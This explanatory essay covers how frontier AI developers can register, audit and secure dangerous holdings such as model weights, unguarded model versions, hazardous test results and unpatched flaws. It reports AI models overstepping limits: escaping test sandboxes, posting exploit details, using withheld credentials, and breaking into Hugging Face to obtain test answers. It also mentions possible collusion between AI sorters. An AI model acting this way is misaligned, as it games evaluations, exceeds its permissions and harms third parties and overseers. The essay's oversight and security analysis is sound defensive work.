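# Internal and External Oversight of Dangerous Capabilities Held by AI Developers

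## What AI developers hold and how it can be overseen

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep things on their own computers that could do great harm if someone stole, leaked or misused them. These include finished models, partly trained copies, versions without safeguards, results of tests on weapons-related tasks, and lists of unpatched software flaws. A holding is anything a developer keeps that gives whoever has it a dangerous capability. Oversight of holdings can be internal, by the company's own staff, auditors and board, or external, by independent auditors and governments.

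"Dangerous capability inventory" is a descriptive phrase for a developer's holdings and the record it keeps of them. No public standard defines one. The closest is a line in an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep a "secure internal registry" of every device and location that stores the parameters of their unreleased models. The registry covers only models, so it would not list a file of unpatched software flaws. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes going further. Companies would inventory every model they use internally, and then consider a broader "artifact inventory" that includes training data and proprietary algorithms.

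### A model in internal use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it would not make it generally available. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive work.

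For the six weeks in between, the model was in internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models before or without public release. Frontier companies normally use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Some models are never released. Anthropic's staff also make heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

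Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to restrict it to a small testing group for 24 hours, a step it had not taken with earlier models. During that time, staff from three teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. Security specialists, for instance, tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, and it refused. After research leaders reviewed the teams' joint recommendation, the wider staff got access to the model.

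The review missed the most serious behavior that followed. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed test computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In other cases it found credentials that staff had deliberately withheld from it. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It says that a 24-hour review was better suited to catching blatant failures, and that the tests included too few of the long working sessions in which the problems later appeared.

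On the day Anthropic launched the partner program, an unauthorized group of users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through access the company had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers this perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic. By that account, the group needed only a working login and did not have to steal a copy of the model.

### What a developer can lose

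A trained model consists of weights (called "parameters" in the EU code), the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. This is why Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, stress that controls on a model's behavior do not protect its weights from theft. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists accelerated cyberattacks and novel pandemics as possible results of such a theft. It puts the leading companies' defenses at about the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal syndicates but not well-resourced states.

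During training, developers also save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots". It would be a mistake to treat old checkpoints as scrap, because they may be about as capable as the finished model and worse behaved. Anthropic ran its longer biological-weapons tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because it judged the relevant capabilities to be comparable to those of the final model. Early versions also caused nearly all the incidents.

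Developers make some of the most hazardous copies of their models for safety work. Testers cannot see what a model can do if it refuses to answer, so developers make versions without refusals or blocking filters, often called "helpful-only" models. Under the European Commission's code, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, if one exists. Researchers also train "model organisms" to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior, and they give some models extra training, for example on biological data, to find the most an attacker could extract. A thief who stole one of these models would not have to break the safeguards.

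Such a version can also do damage without being stolen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails had escaped from an isolated test environment, along with a stronger unreleased model. The models broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

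That test was a dangerous-capability evaluation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from several AI companies and universities, uses the term and distinguishes what harm a model is capable of from whether it is inclined to do it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes capability as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dangerous-capability evaluations typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that developers promise in their published safety policies to run these tests and to tighten protection of a model's weights when it comes close to a dangerous threshold.

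Some test results and discoveries are hazardous findings, meaning that they would themselves help an attacker. In one Mythos Preview trial, biology PhDs tried to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack. All their plans had critical shortcomings, but experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Such plans would remain dangerous whatever happened to the model.

The other main dangerous capability that developers hold is knowledge of unpatched software flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview found "thousands" of high-severity flaws in widely used software within about a month of testing, and 99 percent of them still needed fixing when Anthropic announced the model. (Anthropic had not yet said how many it had validated, so the true number may be lower.) One of the flaws had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A list of flaws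 fits in an email, whereas weights are enormous files that need expensive hardware to run. Each flaw stays dangerous until the software's maintainers issue a fix and users install it.

### Keeping account of it

A register lists every holding, where it is kept, who may use it, and its custodian, the named person or team responsible for it. Custody means being in charge of a holding day to day. Accountability means the custodian must also explain any loss or misuse to someone with the power to act on it. For example, a folder of test results that four teams can open but no one is responsible for has no custodian and no one who must explain its loss or misuse.

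A sign-off is a recorded internal decision that a holding may be created, copied, used, moved or released. Anthropic's research leaders gave one when they opened Mythos Preview to staff. That sign-off covered use inside the company. Giving the partners access was a separate decision with different risks.

The two main forms of checking are self-audits, in which people inside the company examine controls they do not run, and external inventories, in which outsiders periodically compare the register with what exists. The outsiders can start from the register and look for each item, which is an existence test, or start from the company's storage and accounts and check whether everything dangerous they find is on the register, which is a completeness test. Any mismatch is a discrepancy. The completeness test is much harder because it requires searching places where nobody has said there is anything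 to find. Copying makes it harder still, because someone who copies a set of weights leaves the original in place.

### Who checks whom

The first level of oversight consists of the people who run the controls: the engineers who manage storage and logins, the teams that test models, and the managers who sign off. Other insiders, one level up, check their work. In most large companies, this is the job of the internal audit department. Gomez and colleagues define internal audit as giving independent assurance about governance, risk management and controls, and reporting directly to the board. The direct reporting line matters because auditors who reported to the head of research would have to evaluate their own boss.

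Outsiders can check both of these groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover internal use and information security as well as released products. The board and, increasingly, governments are at the top, where they receive the reports and can act on them.

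The EU code has a version of this structure. A board committee oversees risk, executives are responsible for managing it, and another executive, who cannot also run research or product development, monitors it. But the code lists internal audit functions and outside auditors only "if available", which leaves the middle layers of oversight weak. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. In California, developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a single adviser reviews them, according to Transformer. Transformer also reports that Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but only to check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

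Each layer of oversight relies mostly on what the layer below passes up. This limits even METR's work with Anthropic, which is among the best existing examples of outside review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's periodic written assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, and recommended better surveys of staff who use the models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's earlier review of a report on sabotage risk relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the underlying sensitive evidence. This kind of review is useful for scrutinizing an argument, but it doesn't independently inventory what Anthropic holds and would be unlikely to turn up a checkpoint that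 Anthropic itself had forgotten.

### Insiders or outsiders

Internal oversight has advantages in knowledge and speed. In-house auditors see how safety processes work day to day and can follow a repair over months. According to Gomez and colleagues, an outside firm may struggle to tell whether a control works in practice. Anthropic's internal review took 24 hours, though it had real gaps, whereas a formal audit often takes several weeks. OpenAI also withdrew an unreleased model from internal use, though no law required it to, after the model hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private.

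The need for secrecy may be the best argument for internal oversight. An employee can inspect weights or a list of flaws without removing them from the company's protected systems. Each outsider who sees them is another person whom the company must trust and attackers could bribe or hack. The reported Mythos Preview breach happened through a contractor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) favor more disclosure in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, but accept that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them.

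Companies that audit themselves, however, are "checking their own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it, noting that approach's poor record in other industries. Even an honest and competent self-audit has trouble convincing outsiders. Outside reviewers can also find vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new ones. This doesn't prove that his independence made the difference, since an in-house team with the same time and brief might have found them too.

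The other argument is that a developer's tests can harm people outside the company. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test models and no way of knowing that the test was under way. Drug companies must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols before and during testing, when the risks are least understood. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where governments and the public generally lack basic information about how companies use their models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that governance of internal use "appears absent". California, New York and the EU have since adopted rules or codes that address it, but companies still have considerable control over what outsiders learn and when. According to Transformer, OpenAI appears to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public about the model that published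 its own results.

Most people on either side want both internal and external oversight, and they disagree mainly over how much outsiders may see. Gomez and colleagues lean toward having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on the company's word, and they rank audits on four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches only the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. An external inventory needs access toward the upper end of that scale, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can confirm that the listed holdings exist but cannot find unlisted ones.

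## Deciding what goes on the register

Nobody can check a register until the developer has decided which things belong on it and what counts as one entry. A company could truthfully describe the same set of disks as holding one model, eight versions or eighty copies, depending on what it counts. There is no standard unit, so two companies with similar holdings could report very different totals, and an auditor who found an unlisted file couldn't tell whether it should have been on the register.

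Model weights are the natural place to start. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of defenses against the most capable states, also counts AI research and software, model inputs and model outputs as critical assets. An attacker could poison the inputs, or use the outputs to train an imitation of the model. Listing every input and output would be impractical, but a register of dangerous capabilities needs only the hazardous ones, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen.

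### What counts as one entry

It makes sense to register weights by version, meaning one particular set of learned numbers. A checkpoint from halfway through training is a separate version from the finished model because its numbers are different. So is a fine-tuned copy, which staff have trained further on extra data. Compressed copies are harder to classify. Developers often store each number with fewer bits so that the model takes up less space and costs less to run. The compressed model behaves almost identically and is also worth stealing, but it is a different file. The register can list each format under its version, and each physical copy under its format.

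Anthropic uses a coarser unit in the list of models in its February 2026 risk report. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the list appears to put all derivatives of Claude Opus 4.6 under that one name, including those the company never meant to release. That may be enough for a public document, but an auditor couldn't use it to notice that a derivative had gone missing. The essay recommends that companies account for several kinds of derivative, including models tuned for vetted users in risky fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Cyber, for example, had extra training in hacking and fewer restrictions, so listing it only as "GPT-5.4" would understate what a thief could do with it.

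Versions of a model without safeguards need their own entries, even when they have no separate file. Staff can train refusals out of a model, which produces new weights, or they can leave the weights unchanged and switch off the surrounding filters. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. They share the same weights, but Fable 5, which is for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse. A register of files would list them as one item, even though Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Each configuration should therefore have an entry that identifies the weights it runs on.

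Some of these configurations run on other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company had deliberately run them without cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup let them reach the internet. A register that covered only the company's own network would have left out the evaluator's setup.

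Hazardous test material comes in much larger quantities. One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, most of them harmless, and an entry for each would bury the few that matter. It is better to have one entry per campaign, meaning one set of questions put to one model version between two dates, with any dangerous output flagged and stored separately. The question set should have its own entry, since testers reuse it and good questions about making a weapon can reveal which steps are hard. Anthropic discovered its three incidents by going back over 141,006 test runs, and Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a letter asking what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. With entries by campaign, Anthropic could answer that quickly. The office also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and someone would have to read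 the transcripts to answer that.

The register should list each undisclosed vulnerability separately, because each has its own maintainer and fix date. This will make the list long. Anthropic's program with outside partners found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most entries can close once users have installed the fix, but others could stay open for years, possibly including some of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026.

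The last class is routes of access, such as keys and exemption flags. A key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and an exemption flag is a setting that turns off filters for certain users. Either can let someone use a dangerous model without having a copy of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key and had used models outside their assigned work. (This may be the contractor breach that *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions.) The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Because a new model can change how dangerous an existing route is, the route's entry needs updating whenever it gives access to one.

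Routes are also easy to overlook. Anthropic has since conceded that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors rate a model's answers on these platforms, which were running without biological filters at the time.

### Research know-how

Knowledge of how to build a powerful model is also worth stealing, but it is very hard to list. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights, raw data and anything already public. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

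Unlike stolen weights, stolen know-how, such as a new training method, can be applied to one model after another. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers, though some methods require far less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a model after its main training, which could let a small team raise the capabilities of a model that anyone can download.

Insights are hard to register because the same one can exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so deleting the document leaves the other copies. The study lists four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. An insight's value does not indicate its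 size. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The study counts 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights. Its 20 experts rated spying through people and other methods that don't involve hacking as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which means reducing how many people know the whole of an insight and how many machines hold it. The study leaves each company to decide which insights to compartmentalize.

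A register entry for a research insight could still give it a code name, point to the main documents and code, and list everyone briefed on it. The entry would mostly be a list of people, though, and nobody can count the copies in their memories or destroy them on a set date. Most research know-how is a commercial secret, not a dangerous capability. It therefore seems reasonable to register only the few insights that the company judges hazardous, and to accept that no audit will show the list to be complete.

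### The fields of an entry

An entry has to let someone unfamiliar with the holding find it, confirm that it is the right one, and learn who is responsible for it. The example in this table is invented.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique, permanent name | V6 |
| Cryptographic hash | A fingerprint of the exact file | 64 characters, starting 9f3a |
| Hazard tier | How much harm its loss could do | Highest: has no refusals |
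| Location | Site and system, including any outside the company | Site 3, evaluation cluster |
| Custodian | The person or team answerable for it | Head of biosecurity testing |
| Authorized users | People and programs that may use it | Six named testers |
| Purpose | Why the company keeps it | Weapons tests of the finished model |
| Date for destruction | When it must go, unless someone renews it | 90 days after the tests end |

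The date for destruction means that anyone who wants to keep a copy must justify doing so. Without a date, old versions accumulate, because storing a model costs very little compared with training it.

A field for the version each holding derives from would be useful. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that audit evidence preserve the links between model versions, training data and deployed systems. If staff discover that a model has a hidden fault, they can use those links to find every copy that may have inherited it.

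A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so in practice two different files will never share one. No one can reconstruct the weights from their hash.

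Staff compute the hash when they register a file. An auditor later goes to the listed location, computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, the file is exactly the one that staff registered. Large models usually come as many files, so staff can hash each file and then hash the list of results. RAND recommends hashes for a related purpose, detecting tampering with a model's weights.

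Hashes are much less help with files that aren't on the register. Compressing a file, encrypting it or changing a single number in it changes its hash, so auditors can't assume that a file with an unfamiliar hash is harmless. Routes of access and know-how may have no file to hash, so for these auditors have to rely on system settings and lists of names.

### Eighty copies of one model

Suppose a developer has trained one model and kept eight versions of it: four checkpoints, the finished model, a helpful-only version, a version with extra biological training, and a model organism that researchers trained to misbehave. The developer stores each version in two numeric formats, 16-bit and 8-bit, at each of five sites, which makes 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 copies. Only the finished model has gone on sale.

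| What the company counts | All versions | Released version only |
|---|---|---|
| Model names | 1 | 1 |
| Versions | 8 | 1 |
| Distinct files, each with its own hash | 16 | 2 |
| Copies across five sites | 80 | 10 |
| Copies, with one backup of each | 160 | 20 |

The table treats each version in each format as a single file. Servers also keep temporary copies, called caches, so that a model starts quickly. If 20 servers at each site each cache one file, that adds 100 copies.

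Counting only the released model leaves out 70 of the 80 copies, including every copy of the three versions most likely to be dangerous by design. Counting by name also hides nearly all of this detail. The EU code's registry of the devices and locations that store unreleased models would cover those 70 copies, but a list of locations doesn't by itself show which copies lack refusals. The most useful register would have eight entries, with 16 hashes and 80 locations listed beneath them.

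Exposure also grows quickly. A sixth site would add 16 copies, and a third format would add 40. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as computing capacity comes online at more providers, some with weaker security than others.

The size of the weights makes the job a little easier. If the model has a trillion parameters, each 16-bit copy takes up two terabytes and each 8-bit copy one, so the 80 copies fill 120 terabytes. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) points out that unnoticed copying is easier to prevent when files are this large.

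### Models that nobody plans to release

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches security measures to known kinds of attack. Its table for model weights recommends that companies "maintain a centralized inventory for production ML models with governance and access control". The idea is that a company can't restrict access to a model it has lost track of. The table links the measure to model theft and to "improper inventory management", a recognized weakness in which companies forget about old software interfaces that are still online.

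The word "production" is a problem because engineers normally use it for systems doing live work. Read literally, the recommendation would leave out checkpoints and test versions, and perhaps models that only staff use. This may not matter much to most readers of the guide, which covers AI systems of every kind. A hospital that runs one diagnostic model, for example, has little else to list. But a frontier developer that followed the recommendation literally would leave out models that belong on the register.

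A register of released models would omit Anthropic's Model 2, which was probably the company's most capable model as of mid-July 2026. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. Staff nonetheless use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The gap on Anthropic's general capability index was much smaller, about 1.5 points with wide error bars.

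Assigning Model 2 a hazard tier would also have been difficult. According to The Next Web, it had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability. A company that waited for test results before registering a model would leave the models it understood least off the register. A better default, which RAND suggested in 2024, is to protect potentially risky models until someone has assessed them.

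The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in a risk report. Charnock and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. An unreleased model has no customers to complain about it and few outside researchers to probe it, so if it is missing from the register, people outside the team that trained it may not know it exists.

### How wide to make the register

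The main choice is between a wide register, which lists anything that might be dangerous, and a narrow one, which lists only what plainly is. The obvious objection to a wide register is that it takes more work. Researchers save checkpoints constantly, and if they have to fill in eight fields by hand for each one, they will start skipping the form. Software can do some of this work. SecurityBrief UK describes a Google tool that automatically documents the AI models running on a company's systems, whereas many older tools record only what the company intended to run. Such a tool would help with models in use, but it would not find a checkpoint stored on a disk or a spreadsheet of software flaws.

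A wide register is also a valuable target for thieves, because it would show an attacker which site holds the version without refusals and which six people can open it. For software flaws, even the title of an entry can reveal too much, since a skilled attacker who reads "memory error in the login code" knows where to look. Entries for flaws should carry a neutral identifier, and the custodian should hold the details separately. The register itself should have an entry in the highest tier.

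A narrow register is cheaper and safer to keep, but its omissions go unnoticed because nobody looks for things that were never listed. The choice of definition can cause such omissions. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models as those that carry out privileged tasks within a lab, which works well for their purpose of disclosing how companies use their models. But a register based on that definition would exclude a stored checkpoint, which carries out no tasks but is just as useful to a thief.

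On balance, the case for a wide register is stronger, provided that it records more dangerous items in more detail. Every copy of a model version with its safeguards off should have its own entry. Ordinary checkpoints from one training run could share an entry, with a rule that they be deleted after a fixed period. Models that anyone can download can stay off the register because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of them has no value.

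*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes assigning the tiers with an automated process that sorts every internal model by its capabilities, its access to company systems, the harm an attacker could do with it, and how it differs from the model it came from. Companies might use AI for the sorting, and the essay warns that the models could collude. A researcher could also mistakenly file a helpful-only version as an ordinary checkpoint. It would then share an entry with hundreds of others and be easy to miss, so auditors should inspect the contents of some shared entries.

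## Controlling copies, access and transfers

A register goes out of date the first time someone copies a file without recording it. Custody means working daily to prevent this by limiting where copies can be and who can use them. Each control also leaves a record that an auditor can later compare with the register.

The measures RAND (2024) thought developers should adopt first included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hardening the software through which people use the weights. None was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought companies could adopt all of them within a year.

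### Fewer sites and fewer people

A thief needs only one copy and will look for the worst-guarded. As RAND points out, an extra copy on a less secure system can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Take again the developer with eight versions of a model in two formats at five sites, or 80 copies. Only the released version has to be near customers. If the company kept the other seven versions at one site, it would have 14 copies of them instead of 70, and 24 copies in all. (It would also want a backup somewhere else in case of fire, and the backup would need equally good protection.)

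Storing weights at only a few sites also makes checking simpler. The company can keep a short list of approved locations, and any weights found elsewhere are a discrepancy, whatever the explanation. Without such a list, an auditor who finds a checkpoint on a researcher's server has to work out whether anyone approved it.

Anyone with access could become a thief or have their login stolen, and an attacker with a stolen login can do whatever its owner can. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorized person has a 1 percent chance per year of turning hostile or losing control of their account, independently of the others. With 300 authorized people, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. With 30 people, it is about 26 percent. Reducing the number of people with access lowers the risk whatever the true rate is.

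Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The choice is easier if people can use the weights without being able to copy them. Most work only involves sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, so RAND recommends a narrow software interface that allows this and little else.

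Software needs access too, and its accounts are easy to forget. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access stays on all the time. A developer can instead grant access for one task and let it expire, which leaves a record of who had access, why and for how long. An auditor can compare those grants with the authorized users on the register.

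### Two-person approval

Some actions, such as exporting a version without refusals, should need approval from two people. This stops a lone insider or an attacker with only one stolen login. With the same invented figures, the chance that at least two of the 30 people are compromised in a year is about 4 percent, compared with 26 percent for at least one.

The real benefit is probably smaller because the two events aren't independent. One fake email can fool several colleagues, and people tend to approve requests from someone they trust without reading them closely. It helps if the second approver comes from a different team and has to confirm the exact file and destination. If a company lets AI agents approve requests, two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two approvers, since whatever fools one will probably fool the other.

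The record contains two approvals for sending one file to one destination. An auditor can ask each approver separately what they thought they were approving.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are large, so a company can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If the hardware capped output at one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, which gives the company a chance to notice. The cap should be in hardware because an intruder who controlled the software could lift a software cap.

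RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about caps on how fast data can leave a system. Some called them extremely useful and said they barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful. The two groups may have had different systems in mind. Models produce text in tokens, or pieces of words, that take up about four bytes each. Six testers who each receive 100 tokens a second need only 2.4 kilobytes per second, and a thief limited to that rate would take 26 years to copy out two terabytes. A public service that produces a million tokens a second needs four megabytes per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would finish in under six days.

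Caps therefore suit versions without safeguards, which usually have few users. They don't help protect a list of software flaws, which is small enough to be copied out under any practical cap.

A simpler measure is to block all outbound connections except those on an approved list. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. The list of exceptions and the amount of data each connection carried are both useful records. An auditor can compare the amount of data sent with what the company meant to send.

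### Logs that reveal tampering

An access log records who did what to which holding, and when. Anyone who steals a holding has a reason to edit the log afterward, and a dishonest administrator may be able to.

A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible by chaining the entries together with hashes. The system computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

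h_n = H(h_{n−1}, e_n)

Here e_n is entry number n, h_n is its hash, and H is a function such as SHA-256. If a log has 1,000 entries and someone changes entry 400, the stored hashes from 400 to 1,000 will no longer match. An administrator could hide the change by recomputing all 601 hashes. To prevent this, the system should regularly send its latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an internal auditor. The auditor can then detect any later change to the entries that hash covers.

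This protects the evidence of a theft, but only for actions that the system logged. The storage system should therefore write log entries automatically instead of relying on staff to do it.

### Receipts and destruction

Holdings are especially likely to go missing from the register when they are transferred, because the sender and recipient may each assume the other is responsible for the file. Large transfers can also leave temporary copies on servers along the way.

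A transfer receipt establishes who is responsible for the file. The sender records the file's identifier, hash, destination and approvals, then encrypts the file and sends it. The recipient computes the hash on arrival, confirms that it matches, and signs the receipt. The register shows a new custodian only after the recipient signs. If the sender keeps the original, the transfer has created a copy, and the register should list the additional location under that version. An approved transfer with no receipt after a day is worth following up by phone.

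Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. To destroy V6, the version without refusals, the company in the example would have to wipe ten copies, ten backups and any temporary copies on its servers.

A better method is to encrypt every copy of V6 with the same key from the start and destroy that key on the destruction date. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including any that staff have forgotten. It fails if someone has kept the key or an unencrypted copy. Two witnesses can sign a certificate recording the version's hash, the key's identifier and the date, and an auditor can confirm that the key is gone from the company's key-management system.

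The certificate can't show that no other copy exists. RAND's 2024 study counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. After such a leak, destroying the developer's own copies achieves very little.

### RAND's five security levels

How much control a company needs over its model weights depends on which attackers it is trying to keep out. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories that range from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It estimated that amateurs had less than a 20 percent chance of successfully finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states had more than an 80 percent chance. It then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

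| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of controls on copies and access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An access log; sensitive data stays inside the company |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices; approval by several people; restricted interfaces |
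| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; hardware protection for logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection to the outside, except for models in production; supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent security layers also doubles, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. Anthropic's experience in July 2026 shows why layers matter. After its models reached real systems during tests, the company concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

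Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters for a register because SL2 does not try to stop insiders, whom RAND considers among the biggest risks at that level. Logs get hardware protection only at SL4, so a company could meet the 2024 description of SL3 even though a skilled insider might still be able to alter its logs.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for reaching it by 2028 or 2029. The draft has 43 controls and starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead.

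### The SL3 standard

RAND presented its 2024 levels as rough benchmarks for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime. The levels are hard to audit against. For example, "Centralized and restricted management of weight storage" could mean storing weights at one site or several.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is the current reference. It sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to adopt the controls in stages over six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including their weights.

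The catalogue sorts its controls into families, and an auditor interested in a register would start with three of them:

- **Inventory.** The configuration management family includes a control, CM-8, that requires an accurate inventory of a system's components.
- **Media.** The media protection family covers disks and other storage. MP-5 requires an organization to account for media in transport and document the move, and MP-6 requires it to wipe media before disposal or reuse.
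- **Logging.** The audit and accountability family covers logs. AU-9 requires protection against unauthorized changes and deletion.

These controls are useful but don't amount to a register of holdings. CM-8 covers hardware and software, so a company could list every server accurately without listing the checkpoints stored on them. SL3 is a standard for protecting weights, so a company could make good progress on it while keeping its undisclosed software flaws in a folder that too many people can open.

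### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". ynet notes that the report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

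Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by Protothema. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

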